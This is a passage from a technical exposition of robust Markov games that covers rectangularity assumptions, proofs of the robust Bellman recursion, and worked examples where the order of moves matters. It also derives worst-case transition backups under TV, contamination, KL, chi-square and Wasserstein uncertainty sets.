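The name refers to a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, where any allowed horizontal position can go with any allowed vertical one. The TV sets used so far have this form because each row has its own radius, so moving probability in one row doesn't change how much can be moved in the others.

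A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, requires independence only between states (and steps):

$$\mathcal U=\prod_{h,s}\mathcal U_h(s).$$

Each element of $\mathcal U_h(s)$ is a table with one row for every pair of actions, and a constraint may link the rows. *Roping in Uncertainty* defines both s-rectangular and fully rectangular sets for Markov games. Giving nature one budget per state is a simple way to get a set that is s-rectangular but not fully rectangular. With a budget of 0.2, nature could move 0.2 of probability after one pair of actions, or 0.05 after each of four pairs, but not 0.2 after every pair.

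Full rectangularity amounts to letting nature see the decision-maker's action before it picks the transition, while s-rectangularity makes nature commit before seeing the action (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018, *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*). Nature is therefore weaker under s-rectangularity, and the decision-maker can exploit this by randomising.

An example from Grand-Clément, in which a single decision-maker has two actions, shows that the order of moves matters. Action 1 leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad state, worth 0. Action 2 leads to the good state with probability $1-p$ and otherwise to the bad state. Nature can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1. If nature sees the action first, it sets $p=0$ after action 1 and $p=1$ after action 2, so both actions are worth 0. If nature must fix $p$ before seeing the action, a decision-maker who picks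 an action by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state with probability $1/2$, whatever $p$ is.

### Proof of the recursion

Take an uncertainty set that is rectangular over states and both actions, and fix the policies $\mu$ and $\nu$. Let $W_h(s)$ be the number the recursion gives for these policies at step $h$ and state $s$, and let $V_h^+(s)$ be the infimum over whole kernels. We claim that $W_h(s)=V_h^+(s)$ at every step and state.

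No kernel in the set gives less than $W$. Take any kernel $P$ and suppose that its value at step $h+1$ is at least $W_{h+1}$ in every state, which is certainly true after the last step, where both are zero. Its value at step $h$ is then

$$V_h^{\mu,\nu,P}(s)\;\ge\;\sum_{a,b}\mu_h(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\Big[r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,W_{h+1}(s')\Big],$$

because probabilities are never negative, so lowering the next-state values cannot raise an average of them. The row $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$ belongs to $\mathcal U_h(s,a,b)$, so replacing it by the worst row in that set can only lower the right side further, and the result is $W_h(s)$. Working backward to step 1 covers every step.

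One kernel in $\mathcal U$ gives exactly $W$. For each step, state and pair of actions, choose a row $P^\star_h(\cdot\mid s,a,b)$ that attains the infimum in the recursion. Such a row exists because a TV set is closed and bounded. Since $\mathcal U$ is rectangular, these rows together form a kernel $P^\star$ in $\mathcal U$. Evaluating the policies under $P^\star$ gives the same recursion, so their value is $W_h(s)$. The infimum over whole kernels is therefore $W$, and $P^\star$ attains it at every step and in every state. The same proof with a supremum, and with every inequality reversed, covers the min-player's $V^-$.

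For an s-rectangular set the argument is the same, except that nature chooses a whole table per state and the infimum moves outside the sum over actions:

$$V_h^{+}(s)=\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U_h(s)}\sum_{a,b}\mu_h(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\Big[r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{+}(s')\Big].$$

The worst table now depends on how often the players choose each pair of actions at that state, unlike under full rectangularity, where nature minimises each row separately.

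Grand-Clément reaches the result by a different argument. Once the policies are fixed, only nature has a choice left, so it faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its "action" at a state is the table it picks there. Such a process always has a policy that is best from every starting state, and here that policy is a kernel that is worst from every starting state. Other kernels may be equally bad from a particular start, since nature's choices at states the players never reach don't affect the value from that start. The recursion gives the kernel whose values are lowest in all states.

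### When one unknown affects several states

Suppose a drone flies out to a target and back in a steady wind of unknown strength. The outward leg succeeds with probability $p$ and the return leg with probability $1-p$, because a wind that helps in one direction hurts in the other. We know only that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The reward is 1 for a completed round trip and 0 otherwise.

The drone's chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is lowest at either end of the range, where it is 0.16. The recursion instead takes the worst case for each leg separately. It works backward, using $p=0.8$ on the return leg, which leaves a 0.2 chance of success, and then $p=0.2$ on the outward leg. The result is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, the chance of success with a headwind in both directions.

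Only half of the proof fails here. The recursion minimizes over every row that appears in an allowed kernel, so no allowed kernel can do worse than 0.04. But the rows it picks, though each is possible by itself, do not together form an allowed kernel, so nature cannot reach this lower bound. For any uncertainty set, the recursion never overstates what a pair of policies earns in the worst case, provided $\mathcal U_h(s,a,b)$ denotes the rows that appear in at least one allowed kernel.

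A link between states also affects which policy is best. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one parameter $p$ between 0 and 1 governs two possible starting states, and only the first reward counts. In state A the best action pays $1-p$ on average. In state B the decision-maker can take a safe action that pays 0 or a gamble that pays $2p-1$. Starting in A, the decision-maker is guaranteed nothing, since $p$ could be 1. Starting in B, the safe action is best and again guarantees 0. Now let a coin decide the starting state. A decision-maker who plans to gamble half the time in B earns

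$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

whatever $p$ is, because the gamble pays off in just those cases where state A pays badly. A Bellman equation assigns 0 to both states and cannot produce the 0.25. Nor can it produce the right policy, because the best choice in B depends on whether the game might have started in A.

Links of this kind can make even a fixed policy hard to evaluate. In Grand-Clément's proof, nature controls a walk through a network so as to return to the starting point as rarely as possible. The kernel must satisfy the constraint that the probabilities of entering each point sum to 1, as do those of leaving it. Nature reaches the lowest conceivable return only if the network has a route that visits every point once and comes back to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists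 expect none.

### Why the players' order does not matter under full rectangularity

In the shared-payoff model, if the max-player commits to a policy first and the min-player replies, the payoff $J(\mu,\nu)$ is $\max_\mu\min_\nu J$. If the min-player commits first, it is $\min_\nu\max_\mu J$. Replying is never a disadvantage, so the max-min is at most the min-max. The game has a single value only if the two are equal.

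Consider one state, with mixtures $p$ for the max-player and $q$ for the min-player. Nature minimises the average payoff over all pairs of actions. If it can choose each row separately, the infimum passes inside the sum, because the weights $p(a)q(b)$ are never negative:

$$\inf_{P\in\,\mathcal U_h(s)}\sum_{a,b}p(a)q(b)\Big[r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a,b)V_{h+1}^{\star+}(s')\Big]=\sum_{a,b}p(a)q(b)\,Q_h^{\star+}(s,a,b).$$

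The right side is the matrix game from the previous section. Its entries do not depend on $p$ or $q$, so its payoff is *bilinear*, meaning linear in each player's mixture when the other's is fixed. The game therefore has a value.

Backward induction extends the stage results to whole policies. Let $\mu^\star$ and $\nu^\star$ use optimal mixtures of these matrix games at every step and state, and let the min-player answer $\mu^\star$ with an arbitrary policy $\nu$. If the robust value of this pair is at least $V_{h+1}^{\star+}$ at step $h+1$, then every robust backup at step $h$ is at least the one in $Q_h^{\star+}$. The max-player's mixture guarantees the value of that matrix game against any $q$, so the pair's robust value is at least $V_h^{\star+}$ at step $h$ too. By the symmetric argument, no max-player policy has a robust value above $V_h^{\star+}$ against $\nu^\star$. The max-min is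 therefore at least $V_1^{\star+}(s_1)$ and the min-max is at most that. Since the max-min cannot exceed the min-max, all three are equal.

The value also doesn't depend on when nature moves. The kernel whose rows attain the robust backups of $V^{\star+}$ defines an ordinary Markov game whose stage games are exactly the matrices $Q_h^{\star+}$. That game therefore has value $V^{\star+}$, and by the comparison in the previous section, no other kernel in the set gives a lower value. So nature could announce this kernel before play begins and still hold the value to $V^{\star+}$. In the worked example with values 0.40, 0.56 and 0.68, this kernel is the one in the column headed "Worst for the max-player", and its game has value 0.40.

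He and Parker prove the corresponding result for games with probability intervals and no fixed end. They compare a "player-first" reading, in which nature replies to the players' strategies, with a "nature-first" reading, in which nature fixes the kernel before anyone acts. The player-first reading matches the idea of a guarantee, but computing it directly requires solving nature's problem again for every pair of strategies, while the nature-first reading requires only one solution per update. Because the two values agree, He and Parker can define robustness with the player-first reading and compute it with the nature-first one.

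### A game in which the order matters

Now suppose nature commits at each state before seeing the actions. A defender, the max-player, guards site 1 or site 2, and an attacker, the min-player, strikes one of them. A fault has silenced the alarm at one site, $\theta$, and neither player knows which. Nature chooses $\theta$, or a probability for each value of $\theta$. The strike succeeds only if the struck site is unguarded and its alarm is silent. The next state is worth 0 after a successful strike and 1 otherwise.

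| | Attacker strikes site 1 | Attacker strikes site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards site 1 | 1 | 0 if $\theta=2$, otherwise 1 |
| Defender guards site 2 | 0 if $\theta=1$, otherwise 1 | 1 |

This set is s-rectangular, since there is only one state at which nature has a choice. It is not fully rectangular, because one $\theta$ governs two cells. Let $p$ be the probability that the defender guards site 1 and $q$ the probability that the attacker strikes it. If $\theta=2$, the strike succeeds with probability $p(1-q)$, and if $\theta=1$, with probability $(1-p)q$. Nature takes whichever is larger, so the payoff is

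$$J(p,q)=1-\max\{p(1-q),\;(1-p)q\}.$$

Suppose the defender commits to $p$ first. The attacker's best reply is to strike the site that the defender guards less often, and nature silences the alarm there. The strike succeeds with probability $\max\{p,1-p\}$. The defender does best with $p=0.5$, which gives a max-min of 0.5.

If the attacker commits to $q$ first, the defender makes the two products equal by choosing $p=q$, and the strike succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$. The attacker's best choice is $q=0.5$, which gives a success probability of 0.25 and a min-max of 0.75.

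Nature could also announce its odds before the players choose. If $\theta=1$ has probability $t$, the players face the matrix with rows $(1,\,t)$ and $(1-t,\,1)$. The 2×2 formula gives a value of $1-t(1-t)$, and its minimum is again 0.75, at $t=0.5$.

If nature can instead choose a separate $\theta$ for each pair of actions, it silences whichever alarm the attacker needs silenced. The payoff is then 1 if the players pick the same site and 0 otherwise, and the game has value 0.5 whatever the order of moves.

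| Who commits to a mixture first | One $\theta$ for the state | A separate $\theta$ for each pair of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, then attacker, then nature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attacker, then defender, then nature | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Nature, then both players | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The attacker and nature have the same objective but cannot coordinate their choices. When the defender's mixture is already fixed, they don't need to coordinate, because both can work out which site is guarded less and pick it with certainty. When the attacker has to commit first, a predictable strike would fail, so the attacker randomises. Nature does not see the outcome of the attacker's coin, so it silences the right alarm only half the time. The defender is also at the wrong site only half the time, so the attack succeeds with probability one quarter. If the attacker and nature could both see the same coin, they would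 always pick the same site, so the attack would succeed half the time and the defender would get 0.5.

$J$ is an infimum of several bilinear functions, so it is concave in both $p$ and $q$. A minimax theorem needs it to be concave in $p$, the maximising player's mixture, but convex in $q$. No pair of mixtures is stable under $J$, because against any $p$ the attacker does best by striking one site for certain, and the defender then does best by moving to that site.

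Game theorists knew of this gap before robust Markov games existed. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies a team of players who share a payoff and face a single adversary but must randomise independently. The most such a team can guarantee itself is called its team-maxmin value. In the example, the attacker and nature are the team, and 0.75 is their team-maxmin value measured in the defender's payoff. With a shared source of randomness, they could hold the defender to 0.5.

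An s-rectangular version of the shared-payoff model therefore has two Bellman equations, one with $\max_p\min_q$ and one with $\min_q\max_p$, and the gap between their solutions can grow over time. If the defender must survive two rounds of the game above to earn anything, the max-min falls to $0.5^2=0.25$ and the min-max to $0.75^2\approx0.56$. The max-min equation is the right one for a defender who wants a guarantee. The separate-sets model has no shared payoff, so it has no such pair of values. For s-rectangular sets in that model, *Roping in Uncertainty* converts the robust game into a regularised one.

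### Who resolves the uncertainty, and when

He and Parker distinguish whose interests nature serves from what nature knows when it acts. The uncertainty can be *adversarial*, with nature working against the players, or *controlled*, with one or more players choosing the transition probabilities to suit themselves. In a zero-sum game, adversarial nature sides with one player against the other, as in the shared-payoff model. The controlled version is its optimistic counterpart. He and Parker adopt the adversarial version throughout. They argue that in games that are not zero-sum, giving one player control would be unfair to the others, and giving everyone control would require a rule for coordinating them.

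On the second question, their sets are fully rectangular, so nature sees both actions. Their construction can therefore validly merge the min-player and nature into a coalition. In the game with the alarms, a nature that sees where the attacker strikes needs no shared coin, because it can respond to the strike. If nature committed first, merging it with the attacker would wrongly imply that the attacker can hold the defender to 0.5.

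Grand-Clément studies a single decision-maker when nature can change its choice at every step, and finds that the timing of nature's moves can largely replace the assumption of rectangularity. If nature moves after seeing the state and the action, any uncertainty set, however its rows are linked, gives the same result as its *rectangular extension*, the smallest fully rectangular set that contains it. If nature moves after seeing the state but before the action, the set gives the same result as its s-rectangular extension. In both cases the decision-maker has an optimal stationary policy, and against a stationary policy nature gains nothing by varying the kernel over time.

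Nature can gain by varying its choice over time if it must choose before seeing the current state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system has two states and gives a reward of 1 whenever it stays where it is. At each step, nature picks one probability of moving to state 1, which applies in both states. By sending the system to state 2 and state 1 in turn, nature keeps the total reward at 0. If it must use the same probability at every step, the lowest total it can reach with a discount factor of 0.9 is about 4.99.

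If nature chooses its kernel once and for all, the decision-maker can learn about that choice. Suppose that every second step the decision-maker picks one of two actions. One always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and the good action never changes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy tosses a coin each time and guarantees about 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first choice and then repeats the good action forever guarantees about 4.29. The uncertainty set in this example is s-rectangular but contains only two kernels. If it also contained the mixtures between them, nature would choose the even mixture, under which both actions work half the time and there is nothing to learn. There is also nothing to learn if nature can choose again at each visit, which the product over steps $h$ in the definition of rectangularity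 allows.

### What rectangularity costs

Whether a rectangular set is too pessimistic depends on what the uncertainty represents. If the transition probabilities can change from state to state and step to step, the worst combination of rows can occur. If they depend on one fixed unknown, such as the wind in the drone example, the rectangular set includes combinations that cannot occur, and the error grows with each trip. The worst-case success probability for a single round trip is 0.16, but the rectangular model gives 0.04. For five round trips in the same wind, the rectangular model's worst-case probability that all five succeed is too low by a factor of 1,024.

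Without rectangularity, the Bellman equation fails in general. For closed, convex sets and one decision-maker, Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the correct value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. A decision process is a Markov game in which the min-player has one action, so no looser condition can work for all games either. The theorem allows rewards that depend on the next state, and if these are excluded, a somewhat looser condition can be enough.

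The mildest alternative is the s-rectangular set, which Ho and colleagues recommend as less conservative for a single decision-maker. It removes the pessimism about actions, as the coin-tossing example showed, but not about linked states, so it would not help the drone. In a game, it also makes the order of moves matter again.

*Factor* models, which Grand-Clément calls *r-rectangular*, link rows across states. Each row is a known blend of a few unknown distributions, the factors:

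$$P(\cdot\mid s,a,b)=\sum_{i}u_{sab}(i)\,w^{i}.$$

The weights $u_{sab}$ are fixed, and nature chooses each factor $w^i$ independently from its own set. For example, the transitions on a road network might mix one distribution for calm weather and another for storms, with different weights on different roads. If nature changes the storm distribution, it changes every row with nonzero weight on storms.

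Although the rows are linked, the recursion is still exact when rewards do not depend on the next state. Every row's robust backup averages the same next-state values, so the version of each factor with the lowest average is the worst one for all rows at once. Together, these worst-case factors form a kernel that belongs to the set and attains every infimum, which is enough for the second half of the proof. Grand-Clément shows this for one decision-maker, and the argument also applies to a shared-payoff game in which nature picks the factors anew at each step. Max and min can then be exchanged as well, because the matrix entries are again fixed numbers.

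Therefore, a factor model gives the same worst-case value as its own rectangular extension. Any gain over ordinary TV sets comes from restricting nature, in each row, to distributions that some choice of factors produces, instead of allowing everything within a given distance of the nominal row. The gain also depends on the form of the rewards. If rewards depend on the next state, nature may prefer different versions of the same factor in different rows, and evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor.

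Another proposal, called "lightning does not strike twice", keeps separate sets for each state but limits how many states may have transitions that deviate from the nominal kernel. *Roping in Uncertainty* lists *k-rectangularity*, a generalisation of this idea, among the alternatives for single decision-makers.

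## How is the worst-case transition at one step computed?

Full rectangularity leaves nature with a separate small problem for every step, state and pair of actions. Fix one such combination. Let $p^0$ be the nominal row of the kernel, and let $V$ list the values of the next states, which the recursion has already produced. For the max-player's robust backup, nature picks the distribution $p$ that solves

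$$\min_{p}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\ge 0,\quad \sum_{s'}p(s')=1,\quad D(p,p^0)\le\sigma,$$

where $D$ measures distance. This is the *primal* problem. It has one unknown for every next state, and a game with 1,000 states and ten actions per player poses 100,000 such problems at each step. For the usual distances, an equivalent *dual* problem has only one or two unknowns.

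### Why one or two unknowns are enough

Only two constraints link the probabilities of different next states: they must sum to 1, and together they must stay within the distance budget $\sigma$. Both constraints can be moved into nature's objective using multipliers, $\lambda\ge 0$ for the distance and $\beta$ for the sum. Each next state then adds a separate term to the objective, so nature can choose each probability independently. For any multipliers, the resulting minimum is at most the true one, because the constraint terms are never positive for a distribution that meets the constraints. The multipliers that make this minimum largest give the true minimum exactly.

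The calculation is simplest for distances of the form $\sum_{s'}p^0(s')\,f\big(p(s')/p^0(s')\big)$ with $f$ convex. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers three of them. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $f(t)$ is $t\log t$. The chi-square distance uses the squared deviation $(t-1)^2$, and total variation uses half the absolute deviation, $\tfrac12|t-1|$. Writing $\mathbb E_0$ for the expectation under $p^0$, the dual is

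$$\max_{\lambda>0,\ \beta}\ \Big\{\beta-\lambda\sigma-\lambda\,\mathbb E_0\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\beta-V}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad f^*(u)=\max_{t\ge0}\{ut-f(t)\}.$$

The unknown distribution $p$ no longer appears, and the only average left is under the nominal row. Zhou and Wei therefore fit the two dual variables, as functions of the state and both actions, to samples of nominal transitions.

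### Total variation

For a total variation (TV) set, nature can solve the primal problem directly. It moves probability from the most valuable next state to the least valuable one. When the most valuable state has no probability left, nature takes from the second most valuable, and so on until it has moved $\sigma$ in total.

Ho and colleagues illustrate this with four next states worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, whose nominal probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The nominal average is 2.6. The first 0.2 of budget empties the state worth 4 and lowers the average to 2.0. The next 0.3 empties the state worth 3 and lowers it to 1.4, and a further 0.4 brings it to 1.0, where all the probability is on the worst state. The average falls by 3 per unit of budget in the first stage, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

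Ho and colleagues measure the budget in the $L_1$ norm, the sum of absolute differences between two distributions, which ranges from 0 to 2. An $L_1$ radius is twice the equivalent TV radius, a conversion that *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses. Putting a TV radius into an $L_1$ formula unchanged gives nature half the intended budget.

Their method also covers weighted norms, which count changes to some probabilities more heavily than changes to others. The worst state is then no longer the only one that receives probability. In one example, probability first moves from the best state to another state, and later from that state to the worst.

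The dual for TV has a single unknown, a ceiling $\alpha$ between the lowest and highest next-state values. Shi and colleagues write it with a clipped value function $[V]_\alpha$, which equals $V$ but replaces every value above $\alpha$ with $\alpha$:

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \Big\{\mathbb E_0\big[[V]_\alpha\big]-\sigma\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

To prove the formula, take any $\alpha$ and any $p$ in the set. Clipping never raises a value, so the average of $V$ under $p$ is at least the average of $[V]_\alpha$ under $p$. Moving at most $\sigma$ of probability changes the average of $[V]_\alpha$ by at most $\sigma$ times the range of $[V]_\alpha$, which is $\alpha-\min V$. Every $\alpha$ therefore gives a lower bound on the backup. The greedy method attains the bound when $\alpha$ is the value of the last donor state, where the budget ran out.

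In the earlier stage game, the pair $(a_2,b_2)$ has nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0 of a win, draw and loss, with values 1, 0.5 and 0, and $\sigma=0.2$. At $\alpha=1$ nothing is clipped, and the formula gives $0.6-0.2\times1=0.4$. At $\alpha=0.5$ a win is clipped to the value of a draw, and the formula gives $0.5-0.2\times0.5=0.4$. Every $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 also gives 0.4, because $\sigma$ exactly equals the probability of a win, so either the win or the draw can be treated as the last state to lose probability. At $\alpha=0.25$, which is too low, the formula gives only 0.2.

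For TV sets, the primal is a linear program that the greedy method solves after one sort. Shi and colleagues justify the dual by saying that the effort of solving the primal grows exponentially with the number of states, which overstates the difficulty in this case. The dual is still convenient because, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, it requires a search over only one number, $\alpha$. The objective is piecewise linear in $\alpha$, so it is enough to try the next-state values.

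The minimum in the formula runs over all states, including those with nominal probability zero, which is why the value of the certain draw after $(a_2,b_1)$ fell from 0.5 to 0.4. The definition of TV through the ratio $p/p^0$ makes sense only where $p^0$ is positive. Taken literally, that definition gives a smaller set in which nature cannot reach states with nominal probability zero, and the draw would keep its value of 0.5. Both sets are called TV, so an implementer has to choose between them.

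### Contamination

The contamination set contains every mixture $(1-R)p^0+Rp'$, where $p'$ can be any distribution at all. Nature takes over the transition with probability $R$ and otherwise leaves it alone. When it takes over, it sends the game to the least valuable state, so the backup needs no search:

$$(1-R)\,\mathbb E_0[V]+R\,\min_{s'}V(s').$$

*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2024) builds its algorithm on this set, which comes from 1960s robust statistics. The set lies inside the TV set of radius $R$. In both sets, nature can move probability to any state. Under contamination it must take the same share from every next state, while under TV it can take the whole amount from the best ones. After $(a_2,b_2)$, contamination with $R=0.2$ gives 0.48 and TV gives 0.40.

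Under contamination, the term $R\min V$ is the same for every state and pair of actions, and adding a constant to every entry of a matrix game does not change the optimal mixtures. The max-player's robust policy is therefore the optimal policy of the nominal game with its discount factor multiplied by $1-R$. In the example, where a loss is worth 0, every entry shrinks by a fifth. The value falls from 0.56 to 0.448, but the max-player still plays $a_1$ 20% of the time.

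The min-player's backup replaces $R\min V$ with $R\max V$, which is another constant. If both players' contamination sets have the same size $R$, their payoff matrices differ only by a constant, so one pair of policies solves both players' problems and the separate-sets model behaves like a zero-sum game. This argument fails if the players use different values of $R$, because they then discount the future differently.

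### KL and chi-square: reweighting what can already happen

With KL and chi-square sets, nature can make a next state more or less likely but cannot create a transition that the nominal kernel rules out, because both distances become infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to a state where $p^0$ gives none.

For KL, the best price $\beta$ has a closed form, which leaves one unknown:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_0\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

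*Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) restricts the search to $\lambda\le B/\sigma$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the values, because beyond that point the penalty $\lambda\sigma$ exceeds the largest value the first term can take. The worst-case distribution is the nominal one with each probability multiplied by $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1. This reweighting, called *exponential tilting*, is steeper when $\lambda$ is smaller.

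After $(a_1,b_1)$, the nominal kernel gives a win with probability 0.8 and a loss otherwise. With a KL radius of 0.08, the optimal dual variable is about 1.15, which multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{-1/1.15}\approx0.42$ and lowers the probability of a win to 0.627. Tilting alone never reduces a reachable state's probability to zero. Nature can put all the probability on the worst reachable state only if the radius is at least minus the logarithm of that state's nominal probability, which is about 1.61 for the loss here.

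The chi-square distance is $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-p^0(s'))^2/p^0(s')$. If the radius is small enough that no next state loses all its probability, the backup is

$$\mathbb E_0[V]-\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}_0(V)},$$

the nominal mean minus $\sqrt\sigma$ standard deviations. After $(a_1,b_1)$ the variance is 0.16, so a radius of 0.16 lowers the backup from 0.8 to 0.64. For larger radii, some states drop out, and the general formula searches for a threshold $c$:

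$$\max_{c}\ \Big\{c-\sqrt{(1+\sigma)\,\mathbb E_0\big[(c-V)_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The worst distribution gives each next state a weight proportional to its nominal probability times its shortfall below $c$, and a state worth more than $c$ gets nothing.

A transition with a certain outcome has no variance, so its worst case under either distance is the same transition. The draw after $(a_2,b_1)$ is certain, so it is worth 0.5 at every radius. This is reasonable if the rules of the game guarantee the draw, but dangerous if the draw only appears certain because a small data set contained no other outcome.

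### Wasserstein sets: moving probability a limited distance

The sets so far do not account for distance between states. They treat a drone one metre off course as no closer to its planned position than a drone one kilometre off course. A Wasserstein set uses a distance $d(s',y)$ between states. Nature may move probability between states as long as the amount moved from $s'$ to $y$ times $d(s',y)$, summed over all pairs, is at most $\sigma$.

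With a price $\lambda$ per unit of distance, nature can decide separately where to send the probability at each $s'$. It picks the destination that minimises the destination's value plus the cost of the trip:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big\{\mathbb E_0\Big[\min_{y}\big(V(y)+\lambda\, d(s',y)\big)\Big]-\lambda\sigma\Big\}.$$

Nature can assign probability to states with zero nominal probability, but moving probability to distant states uses up the budget quickly. If every two distinct states are at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the TV distance.

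Suppose that in the example a draw is at distance 1 from both a win and a loss, and that a win and a loss are at distance 2. Each unit of distance then lowers the max-player's value by half a point, however nature uses its budget. A radius of 0.2 therefore lowers all four entries by 0.1, so the value falls to 0.46 and the best mixtures do not change. The entries fall equally because the values 1, 0.5 and 0 are evenly spaced. If the value dropped steeply between two neighbouring states, such as at the edge of a cliff, nature would use its budget there.

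### The min-player's versions

The min-player needs the supremum of the same average. Any of the formulas above gives it if we negate the values and then negate the result. In a total variation (TV) set, for example, nature moves probability from the least valuable states to the most valuable one.

| Set | Worst case for the min-player |
|---|---|
| TV | $\min_\alpha\ \mathbb E_0[\max(V,\alpha)]+\sigma(\max V-\alpha)$ |
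| Contamination | $(1-R)\,\mathbb E_0[V]+R\max V$ |
| KL | $\min_{\lambda>0}\ \lambda\log\mathbb E_0[e^{V/\lambda}]+\lambda\sigma$ |
| Chi-square | $\min_c\ c+\sqrt{(1+\sigma)\,\mathbb E_0[(V-c)_+^2]}$ |
| Wasserstein | $\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb E_0[\max_y(V(y)-\lambda d(s',y))]+\lambda\sigma$ |

After $(a_2,b_2)$, the TV formula with $\alpha=0.5$ gives $0.6+0.2\times0.5=0.7$, as in the min-player's matrix.

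### The sets side by side

KL and TV balls of the same radius are different sets, so a fair comparison has to match the sets first. Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL ball of radius $2\sigma^2$ lies inside the TV ball of radius $\sigma$, and a similar inequality covers a chi-square ball of radius $4\sigma^2$. For a TV radius of 0.2, the KL radius is 0.08 and the chi-square radius is 0.16. The contamination set with $R=0.2$ and the Wasserstein set above also lie inside this TV ball, so no set in the table is more pessimistic than TV. The third column shows a separate test, a transition that leads to a win with probability 0.999 and otherwise to a loss.

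| Set and radius | Value of the stage game | Backup of the near-certain win | States with zero nominal probability | Work for one backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 0.560 | 0.999 | Out of reach | One average |
| TV, 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.799 | Within reach | One pass over sorted states |
| Contamination, 0.2 | 0.448 | 0.799 | Within reach | One average |
| Wasserstein, 0.2 | 0.460 | 0.899 | Within reach if near enough | Search over $\lambda$; each trial compares pairs of states |
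| Chi-square, 0.16 | 0.506 | 0.986 | Out of reach | Mean and variance, or a search over $c$ |
| KL, 0.08 | 0.508 | 0.968 | Out of reach | Search over $\lambda$; one average per trial |

The max-player plays $a_1$ with probability 20% under the nominal, contamination and Wasserstein backups, about 7% under KL, about 4% under chi-square, and zero under TV. The choice of uncertainty set can therefore matter as much as the choice of radius. KL and chi-square suit problems in which the possible outcomes are known and only their frequencies are in doubt. TV and contamination also guard against unobserved outcomes, but they let nature move the game from any state to the worst state in the whole game, which is impossible in many physical systems.

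### One complete update

Given the next-step values $V_{h+1}$, one update of the max-player's equation at step $h$ runs as follows.

1. Sort the states by $V_{h+1}$, if the set is a TV set. One sort serves every row, because all rows average the same values.
2. For each state $s$ and each pair $(a,b)$, compute the robust backup.
3. Add the immediate reward $r_h(s,a,b)$. The results for one state form its payoff matrix $Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$.
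4. For each state, solve the matrix game with a linear program that maximises $v$ over mixtures $p$, subject to $\sum_a p(a)\,Q_h(s,a,b)\ge v$ for every $b$.
5. Set $V_h(s)=v$ and store $p$ as the max-player's policy at $s$. The linear program's own dual variables give the opposing mixture $q$.

With the KL backups from the table, the matrix has rows (0.627, 0.212) and (0.500, 0.530). The linear program returns $v\approx0.508$, with $a_1$ played 6.7% of the time and $b_1$ about 71% of the time. Computing the min-player's security value requires a second run that uses the supremum backups and exchanges the roles in step 4. Shi and colleagues use the same loop for any number of players, except that each player gets its own matrix and a routine that finds an equilibrium replaces the linear program.

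The backups usually take most of the computation. Let $S$ be the number of states, and $A$ and $B$ the numbers of actions. Ho and colleagues show that one backup for an $L_1$ set takes on the order of $S\log S$ operations, against roughly $S^3$ for a general linear program. Sharing one sort across backups reduces this to about $S$ per backup. A sweep over all states and pairs of actions then takes on the order of $S^2AB$ operations, the same as an ordinary Bellman update when every state can follow every other. With 1,000 states and ten actions per player, that is about $10^8$ operations per step, compared with $10^{14}$ if a general linear program is solved for every state and pair of actions. The $S$ matrix games add little, since each has only $A+1$ unknowns and $B$ main constraints, regardless of $S$.

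Ho and colleagues timed their method on problems with 50 to 400 states and found it about 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a commercial solver, for plain $L_1$ sets and about 100 times faster for weighted ones. Their code finds the backup for every radius in one run, so a user can easily compare several radii.

They also treat a single decision-maker facing an s-rectangular uncertainty set with one budget per state. The algorithm guesses a value $u$ and works out how much budget nature needs to push each action's value down to $u$. If the total fits the budget, it tries a lower $u$, and otherwise a higher one. This takes about ten times as long as the nominal update.

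### The backup as a risk measure

A robust backup also describes a decision-maker who trusts the nominal kernel but dislikes risk. A *risk measure* assigns a single number to an uncertain payoff, and the expectation is the simplest one. Grand-Clément describes the classical result that any *coherent* risk measure, meaning one that satisfies four standard axioms, equals the lowest expectation over some convex set of distributions.

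KL sets show the connection most clearly. The *entropic risk measure* of a payoff $X$ with parameter $\theta>0$ is $-\frac1\theta\log\mathbb E_0[e^{-\theta X}]$, and it penalises bad outcomes exponentially. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, it also equals

$$\min_{p}\ \Big\{\mathbb E_p[X]+\tfrac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p,p^0)\Big\}.$$

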